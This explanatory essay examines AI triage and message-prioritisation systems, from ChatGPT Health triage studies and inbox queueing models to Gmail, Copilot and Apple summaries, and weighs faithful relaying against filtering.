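The most widely reported study of AI triage in 2026 tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched that January. The tool advises patients but does not relay their messages to a clinic, so the study is evidence only about how well a model judges urgency.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each with and without findings such as test results, which made 60 case descriptions. They then wrote 16 versions of each description, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the patient mentioned someone else's opinion of the symptoms. For each of the 960 resulting cases, ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within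 24 to 48 hours, and going to an emergency department now.

In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), the tool under-triaged the patient by advising them to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also gave overly urgent advice in 65% of responses to the mildest cases, though it never told those patients to go to an emergency department.

The 64 emergency responses came from only four vignettes, which covered two conditions: a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, all 128 responses were correct. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the press release from the researchers' institution, said that the tool under-triaged more than half of the cases needing emergency care,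 but not that there were only four such vignettes. The 52% error rate is worrying for patients with those two conditions, but it is not an estimate for emergencies in general.

Other people's opinions also affected the advice. The researchers looked at borderline cases, in which doctors considered two levels of urgency acceptable. The recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses when the patient mentioned a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", and in eight of 240 when there was no such remark. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6. The raw counts give about 4.5:

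(32 / 208) ÷ (8 / 232) ≈ 4.5

The higher figure comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between vignettes.

The study's abstract attributes this to family or friends minimising symptoms, and reports that most shifts were towards less urgent care. But the majority was slim, at 21 of 40 shifts, and some remarks raised a false alarm instead of offering reassurance. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range doctors accepted. The study is good evidence that a bystander's opinion can sway borderline advice, but weaker evidence that it usually makes the advice less urgent.

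Irrelevant medical facts had a more alarming effect in one vignette, in which a patient with suicidal thoughts mentioned a possible method. A crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 responses, but in none of the 16 when the patient also reported normal test results. This matters to clinics because software that ranks portal messages may read them alongside medical records full of normal results.

### The reviewers' objections and OpenAI's reply

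In the journal's published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer doubted that the vignettes resembled what patients write, which is often long and disorganised, and thought that people in a true emergency would be more likely to call 911. Another objected that the tool had to choose one of four answers, when it might give a hedged answer in ordinary use. This reviewer also worried that the main claim depended on so few emergencies, and later argued that the 960 responses should not count as 960 separate tests, because most of the variations hardly changed the answers.

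Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they needed standard wording to isolate the effect of each variation. They also thought that clear, complete vignettes probably made the tool look better than it would with real patients. They acknowledged the small number of emergencies and added the test of textbook cases.

OpenAI's objection was similar to the reviewers'. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI built for conversations where patients can answer follow-up questions. The company was still improving the tool before a wider release. OpenAI had said at the launch that the tool "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). That disclaimer is a weak defence, because OpenAI had also said it designed the tool to recommend how urgently people should see a clinician.

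Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the point about format in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the same 60 vignettes, without the variations, to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but did not test ChatGPT Health itself.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original vignette | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
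| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | One of four letters only | 21% |

Every free-text answer scored as under-triage advised the patient to see someone that day, which the scoring treated as care within 24 to 48 hours. Many answers also told patients to go to an emergency department if, for example, their blood sugar was high. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers considered most of them safe, and disagreed with the original study's claim that the asthma cases clearly needed an emergency department.

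The newer models' 17% is not directly comparable with the original 52%, which includes all 16 variations. On the unvaried vignettes, ChatGPT Health got one of the four emergencies (25%) wrong. These are too few cases to show whether the newer models are better.

A forced choice is an unnatural way to test a chatbot, but it is close to what ranking software does. The software has to give every message a place in the queue, and it cannot make that place depend on a blood sugar reading the patient has not taken yet. The follow-up questions OpenAI refers to would help a clinic's software only if the clinic let it ask them.

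Models also often give advice when they should ask a question. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on cases that revealed a patient's details in stages. When the right step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of responses did so, even though the prompt told the models to be safe. GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and classified the responses, so its tendencies may have influenced the result.

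UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a randomised study in which a model gave accurate triage advice on its own but did much worse when members of the public supplied the information. Some of them left out important details. Some patients who write to a clinic surely do too, which makes their messages harder to rank.

Newer chatbots still miss some urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* looked at 50 responses from each of three chatbots to high-risk questions about breathing problems. Four of ChatGPT-5.5's responses understated the urgency, as did eight of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and eleven of Grok 4.1's.

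### How much a wrong ranking costs

Suppose that messages reach a clinic at random, eight an hour on average, and that one nurse answers them, always finishing one before starting another. Each message takes her six minutes on average, and the times follow an exponential distribution. Queueing theorists call this an M/M/1 queue.

The nurse is busy 80% of the time. When she is busy, the message she is working on will take another six minutes on average, so a new message waits an average of 0.8 × 6, or 4.8 minutes, just for her to finish it. It also has to wait for the messages ahead of it. If she answers messages in order of arrival, the average wait is:

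4.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 24 minutes

Now suppose that software flags a share f of the messages, and the nurse answers flagged ones first. If all messages take the same time on average, the waits become:

flagged messages: 4.8 / (1 − 0.8f)

other messages: 4.8 / ((1 − 0.8f) × (1 − 0.8))

The software could instead rank every message individually, as PMR-Bench does. A new message ranked last would then wait behind every message already in the inbox and almost every later one that arrived before the nurse reached it.

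| How the nurse orders the inbox | Average wait at the front | Average wait at the back |
|---|---|---|
| By time of arrival | 24 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Flagged messages first, 10% flagged | 5 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Flagged messages first, half flagged | 8 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Every message ranked individually | 5 minutes | 2 hours |

If the software flags 10% of messages, an urgent message waits 19 minutes less than it would have without the software if it is flagged, and two minutes longer if it is missed. The average wait for urgent messages therefore falls if the software flags more than 10% of them, which requires it to do only slightly better than flagging messages at random.

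False alarms also do much less harm here than on a hospital ward. Suppose that 1% of messages are urgent, and the software catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 9% of the rest. About ten in eleven flags would be false, which would exhaust staff if each one set off a pager. In the inbox, though, urgent messages would wait about seven minutes on average instead of 24, and routine messages would wait only about ten seconds longer.

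These delays are small only if the software flags few messages. If it flags half of them, each urgent message it misses waits an extra 16 minutes. Ranking every message lengthens the delays further, because a message placed at the bottom waits five times as long as it would in order of arrival. Gatto and colleagues recognise that low-ranked messages could keep moving down the list, and suggest that the ranking account for how long each message has waited. Some health systems already require a reply to every message within 72 hours.

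The order matters more when the clinic is busier. At 9.5 messages an hour, messages answered in order of arrival wait almost two hours on average. If 10% are flagged and answered first, those wait about six minutes, and the others wait 12 minutes longer than they would in order of arrival. If messages arrive faster than the nurse can answer them, flagged ones still get quick answers, but the backlog of other messages grows without limit. Moving a message down the queue can then amount to suppressing it, even though nobody has deleted it.

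### The same calculation for radiology

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration developed similar models for radiology, where AI software flags scans that may show a time-critical problem such as bleeding in the brain. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared reading scans in order of arrival with reading flagged ones first, and found that flagging helps most in a busy, short-staffed department. The same pattern holds for the clinic's inbox, where a flag would save a patient only about a minute and a half at four messages an hour.

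Thompson and colleagues assume that a radiologist stops reading an ordinary scan as soon as a flagged one arrives. If staff did the same with messages in the clinic with eight messages an hour and 10% flagged, the wait for flagged messages would fall from about five minutes to half a minute. The others would wait about 27 minutes instead of 26, so an urgent message that the software missed would wait only about a minute longer.

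Their models also include urgent requests from doctors, which go ahead of everything the software has flagged. A clinic could offer patients something similar, such as an urgent phone line, so that patients who know their problem is urgent do not depend on the software's ranking.

Applying such a model to a real department takes some guesswork. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) examined software that flags chest scans for possible blood clots in the lungs. The hospital's system recorded when radiologists finished each scan but not when they started, so the researchers estimated reading times from the gaps between finished scans. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) extends the model to departments that use several AI tools for different diseases. Each extra tool is likely to increase the share of flagged scans,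 and a flag saves less time as that share grows.

### Removing messages from the queue

Reordering messages leaves the average wait at 24 minutes, however good the software is, but removing some from the nurse's queue can shorten it. If software answered half the clinic's messages and no person read them, the nurse would get four an hour instead of eight, and the average wait for the rest would fall to four minutes. This gives a clinic with too few nurses a reason to want software to answer messages on its own.

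But if the software wrongly removed an urgent message, nurses would never see it, rather than seeing it a few minutes late. The patient might also take the automatic reply to mean that someone at the clinic had read the message and was not worried.

The clinic could get most of the time saving and still have the nurse check every message that the software had answered. If each check took her one minute on average, the average wait would still be less than five minutes. She would miss some urgent messages in such short checks, but she would have a chance to catch each one.

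## AI assistants that sort email and notifications

A clinic can have a nurse check how its software handled patients' messages, but in a personal inbox only the recipient can catch the software's mistakes, and the recipient uses the software to avoid reading everything. Besides keeping out spam and screening calls, email programs and phones now decide which of the remaining messages to put first, and many replace a message's opening words with a summary.

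### Gmail's Priority Inbox, 2010

Google launched Priority Inbox in August 2010. *Email overload?* (Aberdeen, 2010) presented it as an experiment for people who felt overwhelmed by mail that was not spam. According to *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox* (Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater), the system estimated the probability that the user would act on each message, for example by opening it or replying, within a set period after delivery. It learned from what users had done with earlier mail, so nobody had to label messages by hand.

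The system used several hundred clues. Some concerned the sender, such as the share of that sender's mail the user had read. Others concerned the words in the message, whether the user had started the conversation, and how the user had labelled similar mail. Each clue added to or subtracted from a score:

s = score from all users' habits + adjustment for this user's habits

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here p is the probability that the user will act. Suppose a colleague's weekly note scores 2, which gives a probability of 88%. A hospital laboratory has never written to the user, so its personal adjustment is zero. Its message might lose 2.4 points for being from an unfamiliar sender and gain 0.5 for the word "results", which gives a score of −1.9 and a probability of 13%. These numbers are invented, but the real system added up its clues in the same way.

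The system treated a message as important if its score passed a threshold that differed between users. Aberdeen and colleagues found that people disagreed about whether it was worse to miss an important message or to see an unimportant one at the top. The system could not infer these preferences from how people handled their mail, so it relied on their corrections. When a user kept correcting it in the same direction, it adjusted that user's threshold immediately.

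The system classified about 80% of messages correctly, plus or minus five percentage points, and its miss rate was three to four times its false-alarm rate. If half of a user's mail was important, it would have missed about 31% of the important messages and wrongly promoted about 9% of the others. Its true performance was probably better, because people open plenty of mail they do not consider important, and each such message counted as a miss if the system had ranked it low.

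Priority Inbox saved some time. About 2,000 Google employees who used it spent 6% less time reading mail than colleagues who received similar amounts. *A Priority Inbox update* (Takacsi-Nagy, 2010) reported that members of the public who had chosen the feature spent 15% less time than those who had not, but the two groups may have read their mail differently to begin with.

### Why past behaviour is a poor guide to emergencies

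Someone who gets 50 emails a day and one emergency email in ten years receives about 180,000 ordinary messages for each emergency. A system that learns from that person's habits would have no earlier emergency to learn from, and it could rank the emergency last without visibly changing its 80% accuracy.

Emergency messages often come from strangers, such as a hospital, a child's new school or a neighbour who found the address on a parcel. Priority Inbox treated a history of contact as evidence of importance, so it was weakest at judging messages from these senders. Gmail still relies partly on past contact. The signals listed in Google's *Importance markers in Gmail* include whom the user emails, which messages they open and which they answer.

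The system also predicted the wrong thing for this purpose. The cost rule depends on how likely a message is to be an emergency and how much harm a delay would do, and the chance that someone will open the message measures neither. The colleague's weekly note ranks above the laboratory's result because the user reliably reads it, although reading it a day late would do almost no harm.

A mistake could even reinforce itself. If a user had the chance to see a message but did not act on it in time, the system counted it as unimportant. A user who overlooked the laboratory's message would have trained the system to rank the next one lower. Aberdeen and colleagues noticed a mild form of this effect. Accuracy was two or three percentage points higher among active users of Priority Inbox, because the ranking influenced which messages they acted on.

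Priority Inbox's main safeguard was that it reordered messages without removing any. A user who read to the bottom would still find the laboratory's result. But the Google employees also became more confident about archiving or deleting mail in bulk, and they could miss an urgent message that had been ranked low.

### Gmail's AI Inbox

Google announced a successor, AI Inbox, in *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*. It uses Google's language model, Gemini, to pick out tasks and news from a person's mail. Paying subscribers got it first, and Mehta (2026), in *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails*, reported its arrival in workplace accounts in October 2026. It works only in English and in the United States.

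Software that reads an email's text can find urgency that the sender's history would not reveal. The reviewer in Android Authority's *I thought I’d hate Gmail’s new AI Inbox, but it’s surprisingly great* (2026) received a warning about unauthorised parking under the subject line "A new post has been added to the wall". He got dozens of similar emails and might well have ignored this one, but AI Inbox highlighted it. He also found that when he and his partner received the same email, AI Inbox sometimes highlighted it for only one of them.

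Familiar senders still have an advantage. Google identifies a user's "VIPs" from the people they email often, their saved contacts and relationships the software infers from messages. The user's dentist may qualify, but the software has to judge a hospital's first message by its wording.

AI Inbox draws only on Gmail's Primary tab, according to Google's *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox*, so it cannot highlight a message that Gmail has already sorted under Promotions. If Gmail put 95% of urgent messages in the Primary tab and AI Inbox then picked out 90% of those, it would highlight about 86% of all urgent messages. AI Inbox also does not support attachments or encrypted mail. If a clinic attaches a test result to a bland covering note, AI Inbox can judge the message only by the note.

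Every item in AI Inbox links to the original email, and the ordinary inbox remains available. The "Mark all as read" button weakens that protection. If a user presses it after reading a topic's summary, Gmail also marks the original emails as read in the main inbox. The user may have seen only one sentence about five messages, and afterwards nothing in the inbox shows that they never opened any of them.

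### Copilot in Outlook

Microsoft's Copilot assistant labels each new email high, normal or low priority. Microsoft's *Prioritize my inbox* lists the people in the conversation, their job titles and the content among the factors Copilot uses. Copilot tends to mark emails high priority when they ask the recipient to do something. Users have to turn the feature on, and they write at least one instruction of their own, such as "It's about a customer complaint".

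The instructions address one of the problems that Aberdeen and colleagues described, since users can state what matters to them without waiting for the software to infer it from years of behaviour. A parent could ask the assistant to prioritise any message about their child's health, whoever sends it. However, users still have to think of possible emergencies in advance.

Copilot runs in parallel with delivery, so it never delays a message, but it does replace the first line of the email in the message list with a short summary. When the user selects a message that Copilot has rated important, Copilot explains the rating in a few lines. The explanation helps the user correct a false alarm, but it helps much less with a missed emergency, because the user has no particular reason to open that message.

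Copilot does not rate encrypted mail that it cannot read, mail in subfolders, or mail "with very little content". Microsoft does not define the last category, and people in an emergency often write very little. An email that said only "Dad's in hospital, call me" might get no rating. It would still be in the inbox, but a user who had filtered the list to show only high-priority mail would not see it.

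The software also skips any email that the sender has marked as low importance. This is sensible, since few people gain by making their own message look less urgent. Microsoft's instructions do not cover the high-importance label, so a sender cannot tell whether it makes any difference.

In describing its own use of the feature, Microsoft says it has reached 3.7 million email accounts. Running a language model over every message is expensive, and Practical 365's *Prioritize My Inbox Advances the State of the Email Filtering Art* (2025) reports that Microsoft limited how many people could turn the feature on during the rollout. Microsoft later removed a related view of important emails from its phone apps because of user feedback and costs, according to a notice reproduced in itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft Outlook for iOS/Android*.

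### Apple's summaries and priority notifications

On newer iPhones, Apple's software can summarise notifications, move some to the top of the stack, and silence those it rates less important. It silences them in a Focus, a mode that limits notifications. A Focus called Reduce Interruptions is designed for this, and owners can also turn the feature on for any other Focus. Apple gives a text about an early pickup from daycare as an example of what should still get through.

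When an assistant summarizes or prioritizes notifications, the originals are easy to reach. Summaries appear in italics, and tapping one shows the full text, according to Apple's *Use notifications on your iPhone or iPad*. Swiping up shows the notifications that did not make the priority list. Silencing is riskier because a person who hears nothing has no reason to look. The phone's owner can choose people and apps whose notifications always get through. This prevents the assistant from silencing a daycare the owner has listed, but not a hospital the owner doesn't know.

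Apple's Mail program has a similar feature, Priority Messages, which puts time-sensitive emails at the top. Apple gives a same-day dinner invitation and a boarding pass as examples. Mail also shows a summary under each unread email instead of its first lines, unless the user turns that off. In a post on Apple's forum, *Apple Intelligence Mail “Priority Messages” enabled but never prioritizes any email*, one user reported that the feature had never flagged anything, including urgent mail. One report is little evidence of how common the problem is, but users of such features can't tell from an empty priority list whether nothing is urgent or the software has stopped working.

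Apple gives app makers a formal way to mark urgency. An app can assign a notification one of four levels.

| Level | What the phone does | Apple's example or description |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Adds it to the list silently, with the screen dark | |
| Active (the default) | Lights the screen and can play a sound | A sports score |
| Time Sensitive | Also breaks through Focus settings and scheduled summaries | A package delivery or an account security problem |
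| Critical | Also overrides the mute switch | Urgent information about health or safety |

Apple expects critical notifications to be extremely rare and to come mostly from public agencies and from apps that help people manage their health or home. The system resembles military message precedence, except that the app's maker sets the level and the person who writes the message may have no say. Someone who texts a neighbour that smoke is coming from the house can use only the level that the messaging app allows.

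The three companies' products compare as follows.

| | Does the original stay available? | Can the user see why a message ranked high? | Can the sender mark urgency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail's AI Inbox | Yes, by a link and in the main inbox | Google describes the task it shows, but no explanation of the ranking | Gmail has no button for this |
| Copilot in Outlook | Yes, though a summary replaces the first line in the list | Yes, after selecting the message | Yes, but Microsoft does not state that a high marking affects Copilot |
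| Apple's notifications | Yes, after a tap or a swipe | Apple describes no explanation | The app can |

The entry on Gmail's missing button comes from *How to Mark Emails as Important in Gmail* by Mailmeteor, a company that sells email software. Gmail's older importance markers are more transparent than AI Inbox because a user can hover over one to see the reason for it. Google added such explanations in December 2010, after users asked why the software had ranked their messages as it did.

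### False headlines on iPhones, 2024 and 2025

Apple introduced notification summaries in the UK in December 2024. Within days, the software combined three BBC News alerts into one notification that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of murdering the head of an American health insurer, had not shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple. It said the other two parts of the summary, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate.

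Other errors followed the same pattern. A screenshot that the BBC could not verify showed a November summary of New York Times alerts with the words "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) describes two more false alerts under the BBC's logo. One said, before the world darts final took place, that Luke Littler had won it, and the other said that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

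The notifications appeared to come from the news organisations' own apps, so a reader could blame the BBC for a sentence that no journalist had written. The phone marked grouped summaries with an icon, but this helped only people who knew what the icon meant.

In January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for all news and entertainment apps. The same update put the remaining summaries in italics and added a warning that they might contain mistakes, according to The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface*. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders said the episode showed the danger of rushing out new features, as the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reported.

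Optional news summaries returned in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). Apple said it had improved them. AppleInsider noted that only the news option had a warning, in red, that a summary "may change the meaning of the original headlines". Apple is honest about the risk, but people who turned on summaries to read less would have to read the original headlines to check them.

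The faulty summaries are probably weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, understood that they came from a small model running on the phone. A company that wants to keep private notifications off its servers has a good reason to use such a model, even though it is somewhat less accurate.

None of these four false headlines concerned an emergency the phone's owner had to deal with. News errors are unusually easy to discover, because millions of people can compare the summary with the published story. If a phone softened a message from someone's doctor, only the patient could notice, and only by opening the original. Apple had not disclosed how many reports of bad summaries it had received, so the known cases cannot show how often summaries misstate personal messages. Google published error rates for Priority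 Inbox, but its descriptions of AI Inbox contain none.

### What a summary can lose

The errors about Netanyahu and Littler both turned something that might happen into something that had happened. Many urgent messages depend on that distinction. Suppose a landlord writes, "The boiler may be leaking gas, so please don't use it before Thursday's repair." The summary "Boiler repair on Thursday" would be true, but it would leave out the only part the tenant needs to act on today.

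Summaries should be compared with what they replaced. Email programs used to show the first line of a message, which is accurate but often useless. If the landlord began with "Dear Ms Hall, I hope you are well", the tenant would learn nothing about gas from that either. A good summary would be an improvement, as it was for the reviewer's parking warning. But a neat summary, unlike a vague first line, can make readers think they have already read the message.

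The risk grows when one summary is based on another. Sood (2026) reports in *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing tools to more Gmail users* that Google's November 2026 update gave far more workplace and school accounts two tools, one that drafts emails and one that summarises long conversations. Both are on by default, according to a notice quoted in *Gmail Turned On AI for Your Whole Team. Decide Where It Stays* (Alamo, 2026). A sender's software can now expand a short note into an email, and the recipient's software can shorten it again. If the recipient also has an agent like Siegler's, which decides what its owner needs to see, a third model may work from that summary.

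Suppose each model in a chain has a 95% chance of keeping a warning, and each sees only what the previous one wrote. The chance that the warning survives n models is:

0.95ⁿ

If each model in a chain passes on 95% of the warnings it receives, 86% remain after three models, 77% after five and 60% after ten. The 95% is invented, and the calculation assumes that the models make independent errors. If they share habits, a warning that survives the first model may be worded in a way that makes the others likely to keep it too, and fewer warnings would be lost. But no later model can restore a warning that an earlier one removed.

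A warning lost from the summary also affects the ranking. If a second model received only "Boiler repair on Thursday", it would be right to rank the message as routine. Each step would look reasonable, and an audit that compared the ranking with the summary would find no mistake. Copilot avoids this problem within Outlook because it sets the priority from the content of the email itself.

Passing the original along with the summary removes most of the danger. In the example, a tenth model that could read the landlord's own words would have a 95% chance of keeping the warning instead of 60%. A relay could also quote the sentence containing the warning and summarise the rest, although it would first have to recognise which sentence mattered.

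### Messages that exaggerate their urgency

Scammers write "urgent" because it makes people act before they think. An assistant that looks for deadlines, account problems and requests for action will find them in phishing emails too. Apple gives an account security issue as an example of a time-sensitive notification, but this is also a common pretext for stealing passwords.

Ranking messages by the user's past behaviour gives some protection against scammers who use dramatic wording. Priority Inbox gave little weight to such wording from a stranger, because the user had no record of reading that stranger's mail. For the same reason, it was bad at recognising a first message from a hospital. A model that judges the text can improve the hospital's chance of being noticed, but also the scammer's.

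Suppose 1,000 messages get past a person's spam filter, and five are real emergencies that use urgent wording. Twenty others use the same wording to get attention. If the assistant promotes all 25, one in five is a real emergency. If the imitators learn that the wording works and send 40 messages instead of 20, the share falls to one in nine, even though the assistant has not become worse at reading.

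Promoting a scam does more harm than an ordinary interruption, because a place at the top of the inbox can make it look more credible. The cost rule needs another term to allow for this. Let q be the chance that the message is fraudulent, and C_fraud the extra harm that a fraudulent message is expected to do if the relay promotes it. The relay should promote a message when:

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_interrupt + q × C_fraud

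Suppose a message has a 2% chance of being an emergency and a 10% chance of being a scam. Suppose also that missing an emergency is as bad as 500 needless interruptions, and promoting a scam is as bad as 200. The expected benefit of promoting the message is 0.02 × 500, or 10. The expected harm is 0.98 + 0.1 × 200, or about 21, so the assistant should leave the message where it is. If the assistant ignored the risk of a scam, the expected harm would be about 1 and it would promote the message.

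Checking the sender's identity can change that answer. If a check reduced the chance of fraud to 1% and left the chance of an emergency at 2%, the harm would fall to about 3, well below the benefit of 10. Better evidence about the sender can therefore help genuine emergencies get through as much as better judgement of the text. A relay could also promote a doubtful message with a note that it has not confirmed the sender, so the recipient sees both the claim of urgency and a reason for caution.

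The temptation to use exaggerated wording is separate from its effect on a model's ranking. The ChatGPT Health study offers an indirect clue about the effect, because other people's remarks swayed some of the tool's advice in borderline cases. But the study used medical cases and honest patients, so it does not measure how often a scammer could push an email to the top of an inbox.

Recipients can penalize apps that exaggerate the urgency of their messages. According to Apple, an iPhone owner who tires of offers marked "time sensitive" can turn off that kind of interruption. This gives app makers a reason for restraint, as Firebase's downgrades do on Android. It works less well against scammers, who can write from a new address each time and have no reputation to protect. The owner may also later miss a real security alert from an app that had exaggerated before.

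## The arguments for faithful relaying and for filtering

A relay that uses its own judgement can correct exaggerated priority labels, but it can also bury emergencies. The arguments for faithful relaying and for filtering depend on what sources know, how recipients spend their attention and who suffers from mistakes. The cases so far support some of these arguments much better than others.

### The argument for passing priority on unchanged

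The argument for faithful relaying has four premises:

1. The source often knows something about a message's urgency that the relay cannot know.
2. People cannot contest or correct a downgrade they cannot see.
3. When software changes a priority, there may be no person who decided to change it, and so nobody clearly responsible.
4. When many people depend on one model, its errors affect all of them at once.

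The conclusion is that a relay should pass on the source's priority unchanged.

The *Mesaba*'s warning fits the claim about knowledge well, since her crew had met the ice and the *Titanic*'s operator had not. Pamela Hogan also knew about her heart condition before any dispatcher did. The claim is weaker for devices, since software that also checks the pulse can often recognise a heart monitor's false alarm. Even a well-informed person usually knows only part of what priority depends on. A nurse with a dangerous blood result knows how ill her patient is, but not whether the doctor she is paging is resuscitating someone else. A relay with access to the doctor's other calls might judge better how soon to interrupt him.

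Hidden downgrades did lasting harm to the Florida law firm's client because the firm never saw the order and so could not appeal in time. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), which concerns autonomous diagnostic software in sub-Saharan Africa, proposes a test that also suits relays: whether a patient or clinician can stop the software's output from taking effect until a person has reviewed it. Suppression fails this test because nobody knows there is anything to review. This is a reason for relays to disclose downgrades, but they can still make them. Phone companies, for example, send back a code when they block a call. Disclosure can also help spammers, who can adjust their next batch once they learn which messages failed.

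*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition called tracing, which helps assess the premise about responsibility. A system's behaviour must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. Marconi's rule about captains' signatures met that condition. Seattle's nurse line met it poorly, since even a deputy mayor did not know that the city had stopped tracking waits. But responsibility can also be unclear under faithful relaying. At Massachusetts General, the equipment relayed the low-heart-rate alarms unchanged to ten nurses, and none of them acted. The Florida court, by contrast, had little trouble holding the lawyers responsible for settings they had chosen. An organisation can therefore filter and keep responsibility clear if it names the person who sets the threshold and that person understands what a learned model will do there.

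When recipients' filters share a model, they can all miss the same message. Suppose a hospital sends a message to five relatives of a patient, and each relative's filter has a 10% chance of hiding it. If the filters make independent errors, the chance that all five relatives miss the message is 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same model, it could be as high as 1 in 10. Google's low earthquake estimate had a similar effect, leaving millions of people without an alert at the same moment.

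People may also take agreement between two assessments as confirmation when both share the same error. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with AI advice. Some participants also saw two partial assessments from the same model, one based on the photos and one on the specifications. The advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. When they agreed, showing them reduced the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 37.5% to 25%. A patient who checks one assistant's summary against that of another built on the same model could be falsely reassured in the same way.

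One argument for shared models is that a single team can correct an error for everybody. Google revised its algorithm once and the change applied to every phone, whereas Seattle's dispatchers still differ in how often they use the nurse line.

Even if all four premises are true, they do not require an AI intermediary to relay every message faithfully. If the intermediary lowers a message's priority openly and a named person is responsible for the change, that satisfies the concerns about visibility and responsibility. The stronger reasons for restraint are the source's better knowledge, which depends on who the source is, and the risk of shared errors, which depends on how many people use the model.

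### The end-to-end argument in network design

A well-known argument about computer networks seems to support faithful relaying. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argued that a network cannot provide some functions completely and correctly without help from the programs at the two ends of a connection. A partial version provided by the network may still be worth having as a "performance enhancement".

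Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The network can check each packet of data, but a faulty disk or a programming mistake can damage the file before or after the network carries it. The receiving program therefore has to read the stored file back, calculate a checksum (a short number that depends on the file's contents) and compare it with the original's. If they differ, the sender tries again. Since the two computers need this check anyway, the network does not have to be perfect.

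It still has to be fairly good. If a network loses one packet in a hundred, a file of 500 packets arrives complete less than 1% of the time:

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

Resending the whole file after each failure would take far too long, so it makes sense for the network to recover lost packets itself.

Saltzer and colleagues also describe what happened at MIT when programmers relied only on the network's own checks. The network checked data on every hop between gateways, the computers that linked its local networks, but not while a gateway copied the data inside its own memory. One gateway had a fault that swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes it copied. The programmers assumed the network was reliable, and the fault corrupted some of an operating system's source files. The files' owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

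One part of the argument applies fully to urgent messages. A receipt from the network shows that a message arrived, but the sender wants to know whether the recipient acted on it, and only the recipient can confirm that. The *Titanic*'s radio room answered "Received, thanks", and the Florida firm's server accepted the court's email, but neither response showed that the right person had read the message.

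The rest applies less well, because recipients cannot check urgency the way computers check files. A checksum takes moments and is almost certain to reveal damage. A person can check a message's urgency only by reading it, which uses the attention the relay was supposed to save. Trying again is also harder. Saltzer and colleagues note that telephone exchanges need not recover a lost call because a caller who cares will redial, which Hogan did four times.

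The two ends of a file transfer also both want an accurate copy, while a spammer and a recipient want different things. Rickard notes in *The End-to-End Principle in System Design* that Clark recognised in a follow-up paper in 2000 that the internet now had many users, including spammers, who might not care about other people's interests.

Saltzer and colleagues called their argument "not an absolute rule" and warned designers to identify the ends with care. In a live phone conversation, a crackle is better than a delay because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a word, but accuracy matters more in a recorded message, where the listener cannot ask. For urgency, it is unclear whether the recipient's end is the person or the person's software. An assistant that follows its owner's instructions on its owner's phone is arguably part of that end, so letting it filter would be consistent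 with the argument. AI Inbox is harder to classify because the recipient chooses to use it but Google decides how it ranks mail.

The end-to-end argument therefore allows a relay to speed things up, for example by ranking an inbox, if the people at the ends can still find and correct its mistakes. This rule is narrower than a requirement to relay everything unchanged, but silent deletion would still break it, even if the filter were very accurate.

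### The argument for filtering

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. Attention is limited, so a relay that passes everything on also harms some people.
2. Senders exaggerate urgency when it costs them nothing.
3. A relay can detect patterns across many sources that no single source can see.
4. Recipients may ask for filtering, and it is their attention.

The conclusion is that a relay should use its own judgement of priority.

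The deaths that followed ignored hospital alarms support the claim about limited attention, although nobody has measured how many emergencies staff miss because there are too many alarms. A clinic's inbox supports it more directly, because urgent messages wait behind routine ones even when no relay has judged the priority of either. The best reply is that hospitals can reduce alarms at the monitors, so that no relay has to guess which ones to silence. That works where one institution owns the monitors, but not for an inbox that anyone can write to.

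Email's importance header supports the claim that senders exaggerate priority. A defender of faithful relaying would hold senders accountable for the priority they assign, as armed forces do, but that works badly when the senders are strangers. Filtering does not end the exaggeration either, because scammers adapt their wording to the filter.

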